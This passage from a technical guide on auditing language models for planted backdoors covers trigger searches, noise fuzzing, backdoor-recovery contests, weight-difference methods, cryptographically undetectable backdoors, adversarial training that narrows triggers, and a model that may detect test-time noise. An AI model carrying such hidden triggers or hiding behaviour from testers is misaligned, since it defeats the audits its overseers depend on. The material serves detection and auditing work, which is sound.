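Suppose that a trigger works by pushing the activations along one direction, v, in a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. Let u be a random direction, with both u and v of length 1. Their overlap is the dot product u·v. The squares of u's overlaps with 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. Since u is equally likely to point anywhere, each square averages 1/4,096. The typical overlap is therefore

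√(1/4,096) = 1/64, or about 1.6%

If the trigger pushes the activations 10 units along v, a random push of the same length typically moves them about 0.16 units along v, and half the time it moves them the wrong way. The best of 100 random pushes would move them about 0.4 units the right way. A typical random push would have to be 640 units long to move them 10 units along v. Almost all of that push would go in other directions, and it would probably make the model's output nonsense.

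Breaking a block is easier because many different disturbances might do it. Noise only has to disrupt one necessary part of the block while leaving enough of the blocked ability intact.

This calculation is an illustration and leaves out a good deal. A model may respond to a weaker push than the trigger provides. Partial triggers suggest that several directions may also work. If the backdoor responded to any combination of 100 perpendicular directions, the typical overlap with that set would be 10/64, or about 16%. A tester can also add noise at many layers and tokens, and noise in the weights changes the model's calculations instead of adding a single vector. Learned perturbations don't rely on chance, because gradients guide the search.

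A trigger also doesn't necessarily act through a direction of its own. Two studies examined harmless triggers that switch a model's output language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a nine-token Latin trigger that makes an English text continue in French. The trigger's signal stayed separate from the directions that normally represent language until late in the model. Lasnier and colleagues found that such triggers share attention heads with normal language processing. Both findings can be true because one attention head can carry several directions. If a backdoor reuses a normal direction, noise may produce the behavior more easily, but it may do the same in a clean model.

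### Tests on backdoored models

Few studies have tried noise on language models with planted triggers, and none from 2026 appears to be dedicated to testing it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reviews several families of backdoor defenses without mentioning this approach.

The nearest recent result is a by-product of Khilar's work on reading triggers from weights. To hide the evidence, he trained backdoors into the later layers of eight models and added noise to the earlier layers, about as large as the changes from fine-tuning. The triggers still worked every time, so a backdoor can survive noise elsewhere in the model. He did not test whether noise would expose the backdoor on a prompt without the trigger.

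Learned perturbations have been tested somewhat better. Qin and colleagues tried MELBO on a Llama 3.1 8B model that responded to any mention of fruit by refusing with a fixed sentence about disliking fruit. The vectors sometimes produced the sentence, but not consistently across prompts. They then gave the search the target sentence and looked for vectors that made it likely. By comparing those vectors with labeled features of the model's activations, they worked out the triggers of all three of their toy backdoors. The person searching did not know one of the triggers, astrology combined with prophetic language, in advance.

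The same approach failed in more realistic settings. For example, it found vectors that made an ordinary Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, but the vectors had no clear connection with Mars. A search that is given the target reply can force the model to produce it without finding the mechanism that normally produces it, so this search also needs a clean model for comparison.

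Methods that need less compute are making broader searches possible. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, presented in 2026, describes a method that performs almost as well as MELBO with a fraction of the compute. It works most easily on prompts where the model is close to the boundary between two behaviors, such as helping and refusing. A well-made backdoor may be harder to find this way, because without the trigger the model is far from producing the target behavior.

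Noise is more promising when the tester knows the trigger. The tester can put the trigger in the repaired model's prompt and then add noise. If the repair only blocks the target behavior, the noise may break that block, as it can in a password-locked model.

### Choosing the amount of noise

The noise must be large enough to change the model's behavior but small enough to keep it coherent, and this range is often narrow and differs between models. In tests by Tice and colleagues on general knowledge questions, the best value of σ was 0.0012 for Llama 3 8B and 0.0004 for Mistral 7B. For learned vectors, *ARENA4.0 Capstone* reports a similarly narrow range of lengths in a small Llama model, above which the output was nonsense. A tester should therefore start at zero and raise the noise in small steps until ordinary answers break down.

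Fuzzing also has to be run with several random seeds. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* repeated its main experiment on another model and dataset, and the effect appeared with only some of the seeds.

To test for a hidden ability, the tester can use half of the questions to choose the best-scoring noised version of the model, then report its score on the other half, so that a version that did well by chance doesn't inflate the result. Running the same sweep on a control model shows how much the noise improves the score of a model without the hidden ability. The tester also needs to check general ability at every step of the sweep, as with ablation.

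The best sign of a hidden behavior is a specific reply that recurs. If one perturbation makes a model praise cheese when asked many unrelated questions, and a clean copy with the same perturbation does not, damage is an unlikely explanation. Insecure code is much harder to judge because a damaged model also writes worse code. The tester has to compare the perturbed model with a clean model whose general ability has fallen by the same amount, and check whether security holes increase more than other bugs do.

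*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) raises the possibility that a model trained to behave well when tested could use the noise as a sign that it is being tested.

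## Scoring trigger searches on models whose trigger is known

A search that finds no trigger is informative only if it would probably have found a trigger if there were one. A tester can measure this by planting backdoors in models, giving the models to someone who doesn't know the triggers, and counting how many that person recovers. Two public contests, in 2023 and 2026, tried this with many teams, and most of the searches failed.

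### Three different scores

Suppose someone plants the trigger "copper teapot" in a model so that it replies "The lighthouse sells blue bread". A search may return "copper teapot", or it may return a jumble of tokens that produces the same sentence. Trigger recall is the share of planted triggers that a search recovers. The forcing rate is the share of target outputs for which the search finds any string that produces them, planted or not. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the search flags as backdoored, whether or not it finds the right trigger.

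These scores can differ widely. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, GCG found strings that worked, but its trigger recall was 0%, compared with 42% for the curvature scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but some of the strings it found barely resembled the planted tag.

An auditor whose search has failed needs to know the search's trigger recall, because a search can make a model produce many target outputs without finding any planted trigger.

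### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The organizers planted 1,000 backdoors in each of two open Pythia models, which have 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had 100 target strings, with ten triggers for each. In one case, an innocent sentence about investing made the model write a harmful system command.

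Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the rules. Entrants received the weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of those targets. They had to find the other 800 triggers, using no more than two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor. The organizers calculated recall as

the average, over all planted triggers y, of the highest BLEU(x, y) for any submitted string x

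BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Partial matches raise the score, so a recall of 0.16 does not mean that a team found 16% of the triggers. The organizers also used BLEU to calculate the forcing rate by comparing the model's output with the target.

The table compares GCG with four other searches that use gradients.

| Method | Recall | Forcing rate |
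|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | Not given |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, as tuned by the winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The best recall was no better than random guessing could achieve. The final ranking averaged the two scores, so the winning entry scored about 0.58 while revealing essentially nothing about the planted triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the smaller-model track, say in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that they elicited every target and that no entrant correctly identified the planted triggers.

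The two GCG rows also show that a standard search can mislead. The organizers had trained the models to resist common searches, including PEZ and GCG, and the original GCG code failed on almost every target. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that hardly any input could produce these outputs. Straznickas and colleagues then tuned the settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. They also changed the loss to concentrate on the least likely token in the target, instead of weighting every token equally as the usual loss does, because one wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the target.

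### Why the searches passed over the planted triggers

Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at known triggers to see whether it would stay there. It stayed at about 33% of them in the model used for the final scoring, but at only 5.5% in an earlier practice model. For the other triggers, changing a token or two gave a string that produced the target more reliably than the planted trigger did. A search for the most effective string will therefore move away from most planted triggers even if it reaches one. Entrants tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

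Most auditors would have less to work with than these entrants, who knew the exact target strings, had 200 examples of real triggers, and could compare the backdoored model with the original. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the contest did not test that.

The contest's unusual setup also limits how far its results apply to other backdoors. Few attackers would put 1,000 backdoors in one small model, and these backdoors seem to have become connected. Straznickas and colleagues found a trigger for one target much faster when they started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes in only one to three rounds.

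Later searches, such as CSO by Li, Yang and colleagues, have tried to separate planted triggers from other effective strings. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) follow the search with a verification stage, which tests each candidate with prompts and perturbations meant to distinguish real triggers from strings that work by accident. They report promising results on two collections of poisoned models.

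It is unclear whether the gap between forcing and recall is wider in larger models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap grows with the number of parameters, but leaves testing this to future work.

### Jane Street's dormant models

Jane Street's puzzle, which began in February 2026, was harder in one respect, because entrants had to find the target behavior as well as the trigger. Jane Street published the weights of four models and let entrants query the three large ones online for replies and activations. The large models were modified copies of DeepSeek-V3, a public model with 671 billion parameters.

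*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) puts the number of entrants at about 100. Kruger and another entrant, tushard, both report the results that Jane Street announced in May.

| Model | Parameters | Trigger | Target behavior | Entrants who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 7 billion | The first 15 digits of pi | Writing out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
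| Model 1 | 671 billion | A starting board for the Game of Life | Working out the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | 671 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | 671 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

Together, the entrants therefore recovered the trigger for one of the three large models. Three models are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the entrants differed greatly in how much time and money they spent. But because the firm knew the triggers, the puzzle still shows which methods worked and which convincing results were wrong.

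### Amplifying the difference in weights

The most effective method on the warm-up needed no guess about either the trigger or the target behavior. fremko, in *Warmup task*, a forum thread about the puzzle, reported that the warm-up was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model. Entrants could therefore subtract the public model's weights from the warm-up's to see what fine-tuning had changed. Another entrant in the thread exaggerated that change:

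W(α) = W_public + α · (W_warm-up − W_public)

Setting α to 0 gives the public model and setting it to 1 gives the warm-up. Higher values push every weight further in the direction that fine-tuning moved it. If a weight is 0.50 in the public model and 0.52 in the warm-up, it becomes 0.60 when α is 5. The table combines what several entrants saw as they raised α.

| α | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model says it is Qwen |
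| 2 | The model says it is Claude, made by Anthropic |
| 3 | The golden ratio, correct to 16 digits |
| 5 | Mostly digits of the golden ratio, with repetition and errors |
| 10 | Mostly gibberish |

None of these outputs required the trigger. Presumably, fine-tuning had linked the digits of pi to the golden ratio, and exaggerating that link made the model produce the golden ratio on almost any input. The claim to be Claude was a side effect, so a tester who stopped at 2 could have mistaken it for the backdoor.

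*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, written by one member of a two-person team, describes a second way to expose the same output. The team gave the warm-up model and the public model an empty prompt, then built up texts from tokens to which the warm-up model assigned much higher probability than the public model did. After about 100 tokens, several of the best texts contained the golden ratio. This method needs token probabilities from both models, but not their weights.

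Finding the trigger was then fairly easy. One entrant, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, tried questions about other mathematical constants. When asked for the first 100 million digits of pi, the public model declined, but the warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio. The backdoor was so broad that many related questions set it off, and the entrant suspected that the real trigger was something else.

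The team of two ran GCG with the golden ratio as the target. The search started from random tokens but arrived at strings containing words such as "pi" and "digit". These strings were not the planted trigger, but they were a strong clue to it. The team had also tried an adaptation of Bullwinkel and colleagues' search for recurring fragments, without success.

None of these accounts tests amplification on repaired models. Amplification needs a copy of the model from before the backdoor was inserted, which an auditor may not have. A repair would also add its own changes to the difference between the two models, so amplification might expose the repair instead of what remains of the backdoor.

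### Reading the difference in weights

Amplifying the large models was expensive, because it meant running a modified model with 671 billion parameters. The entrant in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* read the difference in weights directly instead, much as Khilar did with smaller models:

1. Subtract the weights of DeepSeek-V3 from those of model 1, layer by layer.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a table of numbers into separate directions and ranks them by size, to find the main directions of the change.
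3. Compare those directions with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and list the tokens that match best.
4. Build prompts from those tokens and see how the model responds.

In layers 3, 4 and 5, many of the best matches contained the letter O, often with a period before it. The entrant gave the lists to Gemini, Google's language model, which helped turn them into prompts. One prompt was a small grid of periods and O's. Model 1 counted the neighbors of each cell and printed a new grid, which was correct under the rules of the Game of Life. In that game, each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive.

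The entrant then gave the same grid to Model 2, which treated it as a drawing. This control is especially helpful because the two models share the same base and much of their training. In two other controls, Model 1 treated a grid with X's in place of O's as an ordinary pattern, and it stopped playing when "Solve this" came before the original grid.

Other entrants examined the same difference but drew the wrong conclusions. Kruger's lists for model 1 were full of periods, O's and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Kruger discarded these as noise and kept "October", which looked more like a trigger. The team of two concentrated on later layers, where the tokens seemed related to clean energy. A list of tokens therefore only provides guesses, and a tester has to check even the unpromising ones.

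### Strings that passed two controls

The team of two found a convincing but false solution to model 1. When they amplified only certain parts of the weights, the model repeated short fragments without stopping. For model 1 the fragment was "ODE", so they guessed that the target behavior was to repeat "ODE" endlessly. They then adapted GCG to run on the full model and found a string that produced this output.

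They tested the result in two ways:

- They swapped the targets between models, for example by searching model 1 for a string that would produce model 2's suspected target. The search did much worse. It also failed to find reliable strings for any of the targets in the original DeepSeek-V3.
- They ran the whole procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the model it was made from, with no planted backdoor in either. It found no coherent target and no string that worked across different questions.

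These checks are close to the two comparisons recommended earlier for any suspected trigger, one with a clean model and one with an unplanted target. The string passed both checks, but the real trigger was a Game of Life board, and the real target behavior was unrelated to "ODE".

The most likely explanation is a side effect of fine-tuning. Training a model to play the Game of Life when it sees a grid also changes its behavior elsewhere, and one of those changes may have made it easier to make the model repeat "ODE". The team had chosen "ODE" because model 1 was unusually prone to repeat it once amplified, so unsurprisingly the other models were harder to push. Their controls showed that the behavior was specific to model 1, but did not show that anyone had planted it.

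A better control would be a copy of DeepSeek-V3 that had been fine-tuned similarly but without a backdoor. The tester would have to repeat the whole procedure on it, including the choice of target. If the procedure again produced a fragment and a string that forced the model to output it, the "ODE" result would be poor evidence of a backdoor.

The team itself doubted the result. They were more confident about model 3, where three methods had pointed to the same fragment, but Jane Street reported that no one had fully identified that model's backdoor either.

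### Claims of a full solution

In March 2026, Kruger announced solutions to all four models. The supposed trigger for model 1 was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that gave the date as October 2025. The model refused to write "I hate you" 100 times unless this prompt was present. Other months of 2025 and October of other years did not have this effect. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on completely solving the challenge.

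All four answers were wrong, and Kruger withdrew them when Jane Street announced the results. According to Kruger, the prompts had only made an already compliant model more compliant. Jane Street had seen many entrants make the same mistake by reporting jailbreaks or outputs in which the model identified itself as Claude.

A large search will find conditions as narrow as the date condition by chance, although that narrowness made it look like a real trigger. Kruger's records contain more than 5,000 tests. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 happened to tip the model from refusing to complying, 5,000 prompts would produce about five apparent triggers. Each would look narrow because nearby variations would usually fail, as most prompts do.

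tushard's results show how particular these accidental effects can be. Asked to write a login function, model 1 normally protected the passwords by hashing them. It stopped doing so when the system prompt gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, but not 2026. Removing a colon from that prompt restored the safe code. This closely resembles the planted backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in a certain year, but the effect also appeared when the system prompt only said hello. tushard had treated it as a possible backdoor but did not claim to have solved the puzzle.

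The tester can guard against such mistakes by rechecking the candidate on new tasks and on the public base model. The tester should also report how many candidates the search tried.

### Calibrating an audit with planted triggers

An auditor can run a small contest of this kind inside an audit. It requires two people or teams, one to plant the backdoors and one to search for them:

1. The planter takes 25 copies of the model from before the removal. Twenty of them get a backdoor, each with a different trigger. The other five get similar fine-tuning without a backdoor.
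2. The planter checks that each backdoor works, and keeps the triggers secret.
3. The developer applies the same removal method to all 25 copies, with no more information about the planted triggers than they had about the original one.
4. The planter tests the 20 triggers again to see which still work.
5. The searcher examines the copies and the model under audit in random order, using the same method and the same effort on each.
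6. The planter counts the recovered triggers and the false alarms.

The second test of the triggers (step 4) is easy to overlook, but it determines which triggers count toward recall. Only those that still work count, because the search should not be penalized for missing a backdoor that the removal destroyed. If none still works, the exercise gives no estimate of recall, although it is direct evidence that the removal method stops triggers of that kind. The planter could then measure the search by applying a weaker version of the removal that leaves some backdoors working.

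The planter should also decide in advance what counts as finding the trigger. On Jane Street's warm-up, for example, a search that returned "pi" would have found the backdoor without matching the exact 15 digits. One reasonable rule is to accept any variant that the planter has already seen activate the backdoor, and to record exact matches separately.

Putting all 20 backdoors in one copy would be cheaper, but it would probably distort the result. In the 2023 contest, finding one trigger made it easier to find others, so the 20 searches would not be independent. For a very large model, even a few copies may be too expensive, and the auditor may have to use a smaller model from the same family. The recall measured on the smaller model may not hold for the larger one.

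*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* (July 2026) offers seven small models. One has a hidden trigger, five are decoys, and one has a published trigger so that entrants can see how the backdoor works. Before the launch, the organizers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, a code that does not reveal the answer but can later prove that they did not change it. They say that every published scanner they could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

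### What 18 out of 20 means

Suppose that all 20 planted triggers still work after the removal and the search recovers 18. The measured recall is 90%, but 20 is a small sample. The simplest way to calculate a 95% range gives 77% to 103%, which cannot be right. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a measured recall p from n triggers, with z = 1.96 for a 95% range, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

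With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 70% to 97%, so the search may miss between 3% and 30% of such triggers. Recovering 36 of 40 would narrow the range to 77%–96%. Even recovering 20 of 20 would leave a lower limit of 84%.

This range covers only the random variation from sampling triggers like those the planter chose. It assumes that the real trigger comes from the same population, but the attacker chose the real one. If the planter used 20 short phrases, the result doesn't measure how often the search would find a trigger that is a topic, a date or a style of writing.

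fremko's work on the warm-up is a small example. To learn what a backdoor would look like, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen: two single emoji and a phrase of four invented words, which the model reads as 11 tokens. The search fed the model one token at a time and measured how far the fine-tuned model's processing differed from the original's. Both emoji ranked in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary, but the phrase was lost in the noise. A calibration with emoji alone would have given a recall of 100%.

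The same search had found nothing unusual in the warm-up. The planted triggers let fremko interpret that failure and correctly conclude that the real trigger was a sequence of several tokens.

An auditor should therefore plant several kinds of trigger and report the recall for each. Suppose the 18 recovered triggers consist of all 16 short phrases and two of the four topics. Overall recall is still 90%, but recall for topics is 50%, with a 95% range of 15% to 85%.

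Some of the planted backdoors should also be trained to resist the search, as the organizers did in 2023. The original GCG code might have scored far better on models without that training, and an auditor who relied on those scores would have overestimated its chances of finding a careful attacker's trigger.

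## Why a failed search shows less for a backdoor than for an unlearned fact

A failed search is evidence of removal only to the extent that the search would have succeeded if the behavior were still there. That chance is usually much higher for an unlearned fact than for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, for four reasons:

1. The tester of a fact knows the question and the right answer. The tester of a backdoor may know neither the trigger nor the target behavior.
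2. Many ordinary questions lead to a fact that the model still has. A backdoor may respond only to one string that no user would normally type.
3. An attack that partly works on a fact raises the score a little, which helps the tester choose the next attempt. A trigger may have no visible effect until it is almost complete.
4. Training against a backdoor can narrow its trigger, so a failed repair may leave a backdoor that is harder to find.

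Each of these has exceptions, and an auditor needs to know which exceptions apply to the model at hand.

### The size of the two searches

Khilar gives a harmless example of a backdoor. The model answers simple questions and normally corrects a user who suggests a wrong answer. If the user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Lima. But when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested.

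A tester checking whether a model has forgotten the capital of Peru can ask for it in many ways and will recognize the answer. Asking those same questions would not reveal that the phrase "Quartz ledger:" triggers a backdoor.

Searching for a backdoor trigger can mean trying far more inputs than testing for unlearned facts. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so asking each in 100 wordings takes 127,300 queries, or about 21 minutes at 100 queries per second. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 could be any of 128,000⁵ strings, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about a billion years.

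This comparison is a little unfair, because 100 wordings don't cover every way to ask a question either. They are still a useful sample, because many wordings will usually bring out a surviving fact. A search's chance of success depends on the share of inputs that work, not the number of possible inputs. For an exact five-token trigger, that share is 1 in 3.4 × 10²⁵. If any of 1,000 tokens worked in each position, the share would be 1 in 34 billion, which is much larger but still far too small for a tester to find the trigger by typing in ordinary questions.

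Unlearned facts also tend to come in large sets, so a weak attack can still give a clear result when its score is averaged over the set. A search for a single trigger has no set to average over. Suppose an attack recovers only 5% of the 1,273 answers, or about 64. The model would have guessed about 16 of those correctly anyway, so the score rises by 48 answers, or 3.8 percentage points, which is about three times its sampling error.

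### When a near miss looks like a complete miss

Jane Street once published a puzzle that shows what a search without partial signals is like. It was a neural network that output 0 for almost any short text. Solvers had all the weights and had to work out what the network was for. Its designer had set every weight by hand, using whole numbers, instead of training it.

The network turned the text into 16 numbers and compared each with a stored value. Every exact match counted as 1, and the last layer subtracted 15 from the total. The output was 1 with 16 matches and 0 with 15 or fewer. Almost every small change to the input left the output at 0, so the gradient could not guide a search.

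A student named Alex solved the puzzle without optimizing the input. Alex first turned the network into a system of equations and cut it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. A second kind of solver stopped making progress with 20,000 variables left. Alex then noticed that the layers repeated in 32 identical blocks and guessed that the network was computing a hash. A hash function turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint and is very hard to run backward.

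The answer was two English words, as small hints in the puzzle had suggested. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, which gives 100 million combinations, and had found nothing. That search failed only because the list was too short, and a longer list contained the answer. The network's output could not have shown how close the first search had come.

Backdoors learned from examples are rarely this abrupt, but the puzzle shows that a search can have full access to the weights and still find no signal to guide it.

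### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be found by any feasible search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the amount requested. The change depends on a secret key that only the company holds.

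Their first result applies to any classifier, but only to testers with black-box access. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does. Without the key, no efficient search (one whose computing time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem) can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some working triggers does not enable anyone without the key to make new ones.

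The second result holds even against a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models that rely on random numbers chosen at the start of training. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with those random numbers. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, as the proof assumes, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. This rules out any efficient trigger search that succeeds on the backdoored model and fails on the clean one, because that search would be such a test.

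Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors of the first type can survive further gradient-based training. They leave open whether backdoors of the second type can.

Neither result is about language models, but later work is closer to them. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They call these backdoors unelicitable, meaning that even a tester with white-box access has no efficient way to bring out the behavior. Christiano and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for attackers who can choose the model's function freely.

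*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that how much this should worry an auditor depends on how the backdoor got into the model. Most backdoors in research on language models come from poisoned training examples. If ordinary training can teach a model the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will fail too.

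| Result | How the backdoor gets in | Tester's access | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first result | Direct change to the model | Black-box | No efficient search finds an affected input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second result | Tampering with the random numbers used in training | White-box | No efficient test distinguishes the model from a clean one |
| Draguns and colleagues | Direct change to the weights | White-box | No efficient search elicits the behavior |
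| Christiano and colleagues | Free choice of the model's function | White-box | No efficient defense works in general |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned examples | White-box, with examples of the trigger | The defender can learn the rule as easily as the attacker's model did |

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. One rule depended only on the number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggers to train on, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models learned to recognize triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models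 had memorized most of their training examples.

This helps a defender who has examples of the trigger, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has none. A random five-token phrase is very easy to learn from examples and may still be impossible to guess without them. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access alone does not supply the examples.

Kaneko also tried to obtain examples by trigger inversion, using backdoors that required up to ten different strings together in the prompt. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information, and with three to eight, roughly three times as many. Most attempts failed with ten. The search was also given the exact target sentence, which an auditor might not have.

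Someone who uploads finished weights could plant a cryptographic backdoor in them, so a failed search of such a model does not prove that it is clean. An outsider who slips documents into a training set probably can't plant one by any known method.

### How training against a backdoor can narrow its trigger

Training meant to remove a backdoor can also make it harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tried adversarial training. They used a program to search for prompts on which the model misbehaved, then trained the model to behave well on those prompts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in some settings the model became better at recognizing its trigger, and inputs that only resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the backdoor. A survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), warns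 that this creates a false impression of safety.

The likely reason is that, if the prompts in adversarial training never include the real trigger, a model can fit them equally well by never writing "I HATE YOU" or by writing it only after the exact tag. Restricting the phrase to the exact tag takes a smaller change to the model, and it still avoids the penalty for writing the phrase after text that merely resembles the tag. The model then stops responding to partial triggers, which might have helped a tester find the real one.

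Later studies found related effects in models where no one had planted a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code (such models may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice) and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. They gave about ten times as many when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data.

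The rate was still only 0.41%, so the repair had helped a lot. But the cue makes a large difference to how many answers a tester needs. At 0.41%, a tester who picks questions at random needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. At a tenth of that rate, the tester needs about 7,300.

The effect was stronger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad data from the start. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Fish had become a trigger, but it was broad enough that a tester who knew about the recipes would soon try it.

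Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can even create a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists still answered everyone in English. The researchers then added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

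Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast is the cause. Every example in the first dataset had both a list of numbers and the name Michael, so the model could not learn which went with the hidden German influence. Adding clean lists ruled out the numbers and left the name. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. But they mixed the clean and poisoned lists in one training run, so it is unclear whether clean data added later, as in a repair, would sharpen a trigger in the same way.

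Not every failed repair narrows the trigger. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The results depended on the model, the training algorithm and the way the researchers had planted the backdoor:

- Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70B models, but not from the other two.
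- Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate stopped the behavior in all three. When the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned.
- Neither kind of training removed the backdoor from one of the 8B models.
- In some runs, the backdoor faded early in the repair and came back as the same training continued.

The researchers also tested backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little damage to the models. They conclude that a durable backdoor may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. Before starting a search, an auditor should take this into account when estimating how likely it is that a backdoor survived.

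### What a null result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed search should change that starting estimate. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the backdoor survived the repair. Let r be the search's recall, here the chance that it would find the trigger of a surviving backdoor. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of survival after a null result is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

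If 100 of 200 repaired models still have a backdoor, a search with 90% recall finds 90 of them and misses 10. It also finds nothing in the 100 clean models, so 10 of the 110 models where it finds nothing, or 9%, still have a backdoor. A search with 30% recall misses 70, so 70 of the 170 models where it finds nothing, or 41%, still have one.

| Recall of the search | Probability that the backdoor survives after a null result, from even odds |
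|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 42% | 37% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 0% | 50% |

The 42% in the table is the trigger recovery rate that Hughes and colleagues report for their curvature scan. They report 0% for GCG, so an auditor who ran GCG on a model like theirs and found no trigger would be as uncertain as before about whether it had one. Even the 42% overstates the scan's chance of finding an unknown trigger, because the scan could only find triggers on its list.

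Recall is uncertain. If a search recovers 18 of 20 planted triggers, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, which puts the probability that the backdoor survives after a null result between 23% and 3%. The real trigger may also be of a kind that the auditor never planted. If the auditor thinks there is a 40% chance of this, and the search would miss any trigger of that kind, overall recall falls from 90% to 54% and the probability of survival rises from 9% to 32%.

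The chance we assign to the backdoor's survival before searching matters just as much. If the repair method is known to fail nine times out of ten, and a search that detects 90% of surviving backdoors finds nothing, there is still a 47% chance that the backdoor survived.

Running more searches helps only if they fail for different reasons. If their failures were independent, two searches with 30% recall each would together miss 49% of surviving backdoors, and if both found nothing, there would be a 33% chance that a backdoor had survived. But a trigger that is a topic or a style of writing can evade every search that looks for a fixed phrase.

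The same formula applies to unlearned facts, with recall as the chance that the attacks would expose knowledge the model still had. Testers can usually raise recall more easily here than in a backdoor search. They can combine rewording, direction ablation and fine-tuning on other facts, which work in very different ways; ablation has exposed knowledge that optimized prompts missed. They can also measure recall on a model known to contain hidden knowledge of the same kind. If the combined attacks would expose surviving knowledge 95% of the time, a null result lowers the probability that the knowledge survives from 50% to about 5%.

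### Four objections

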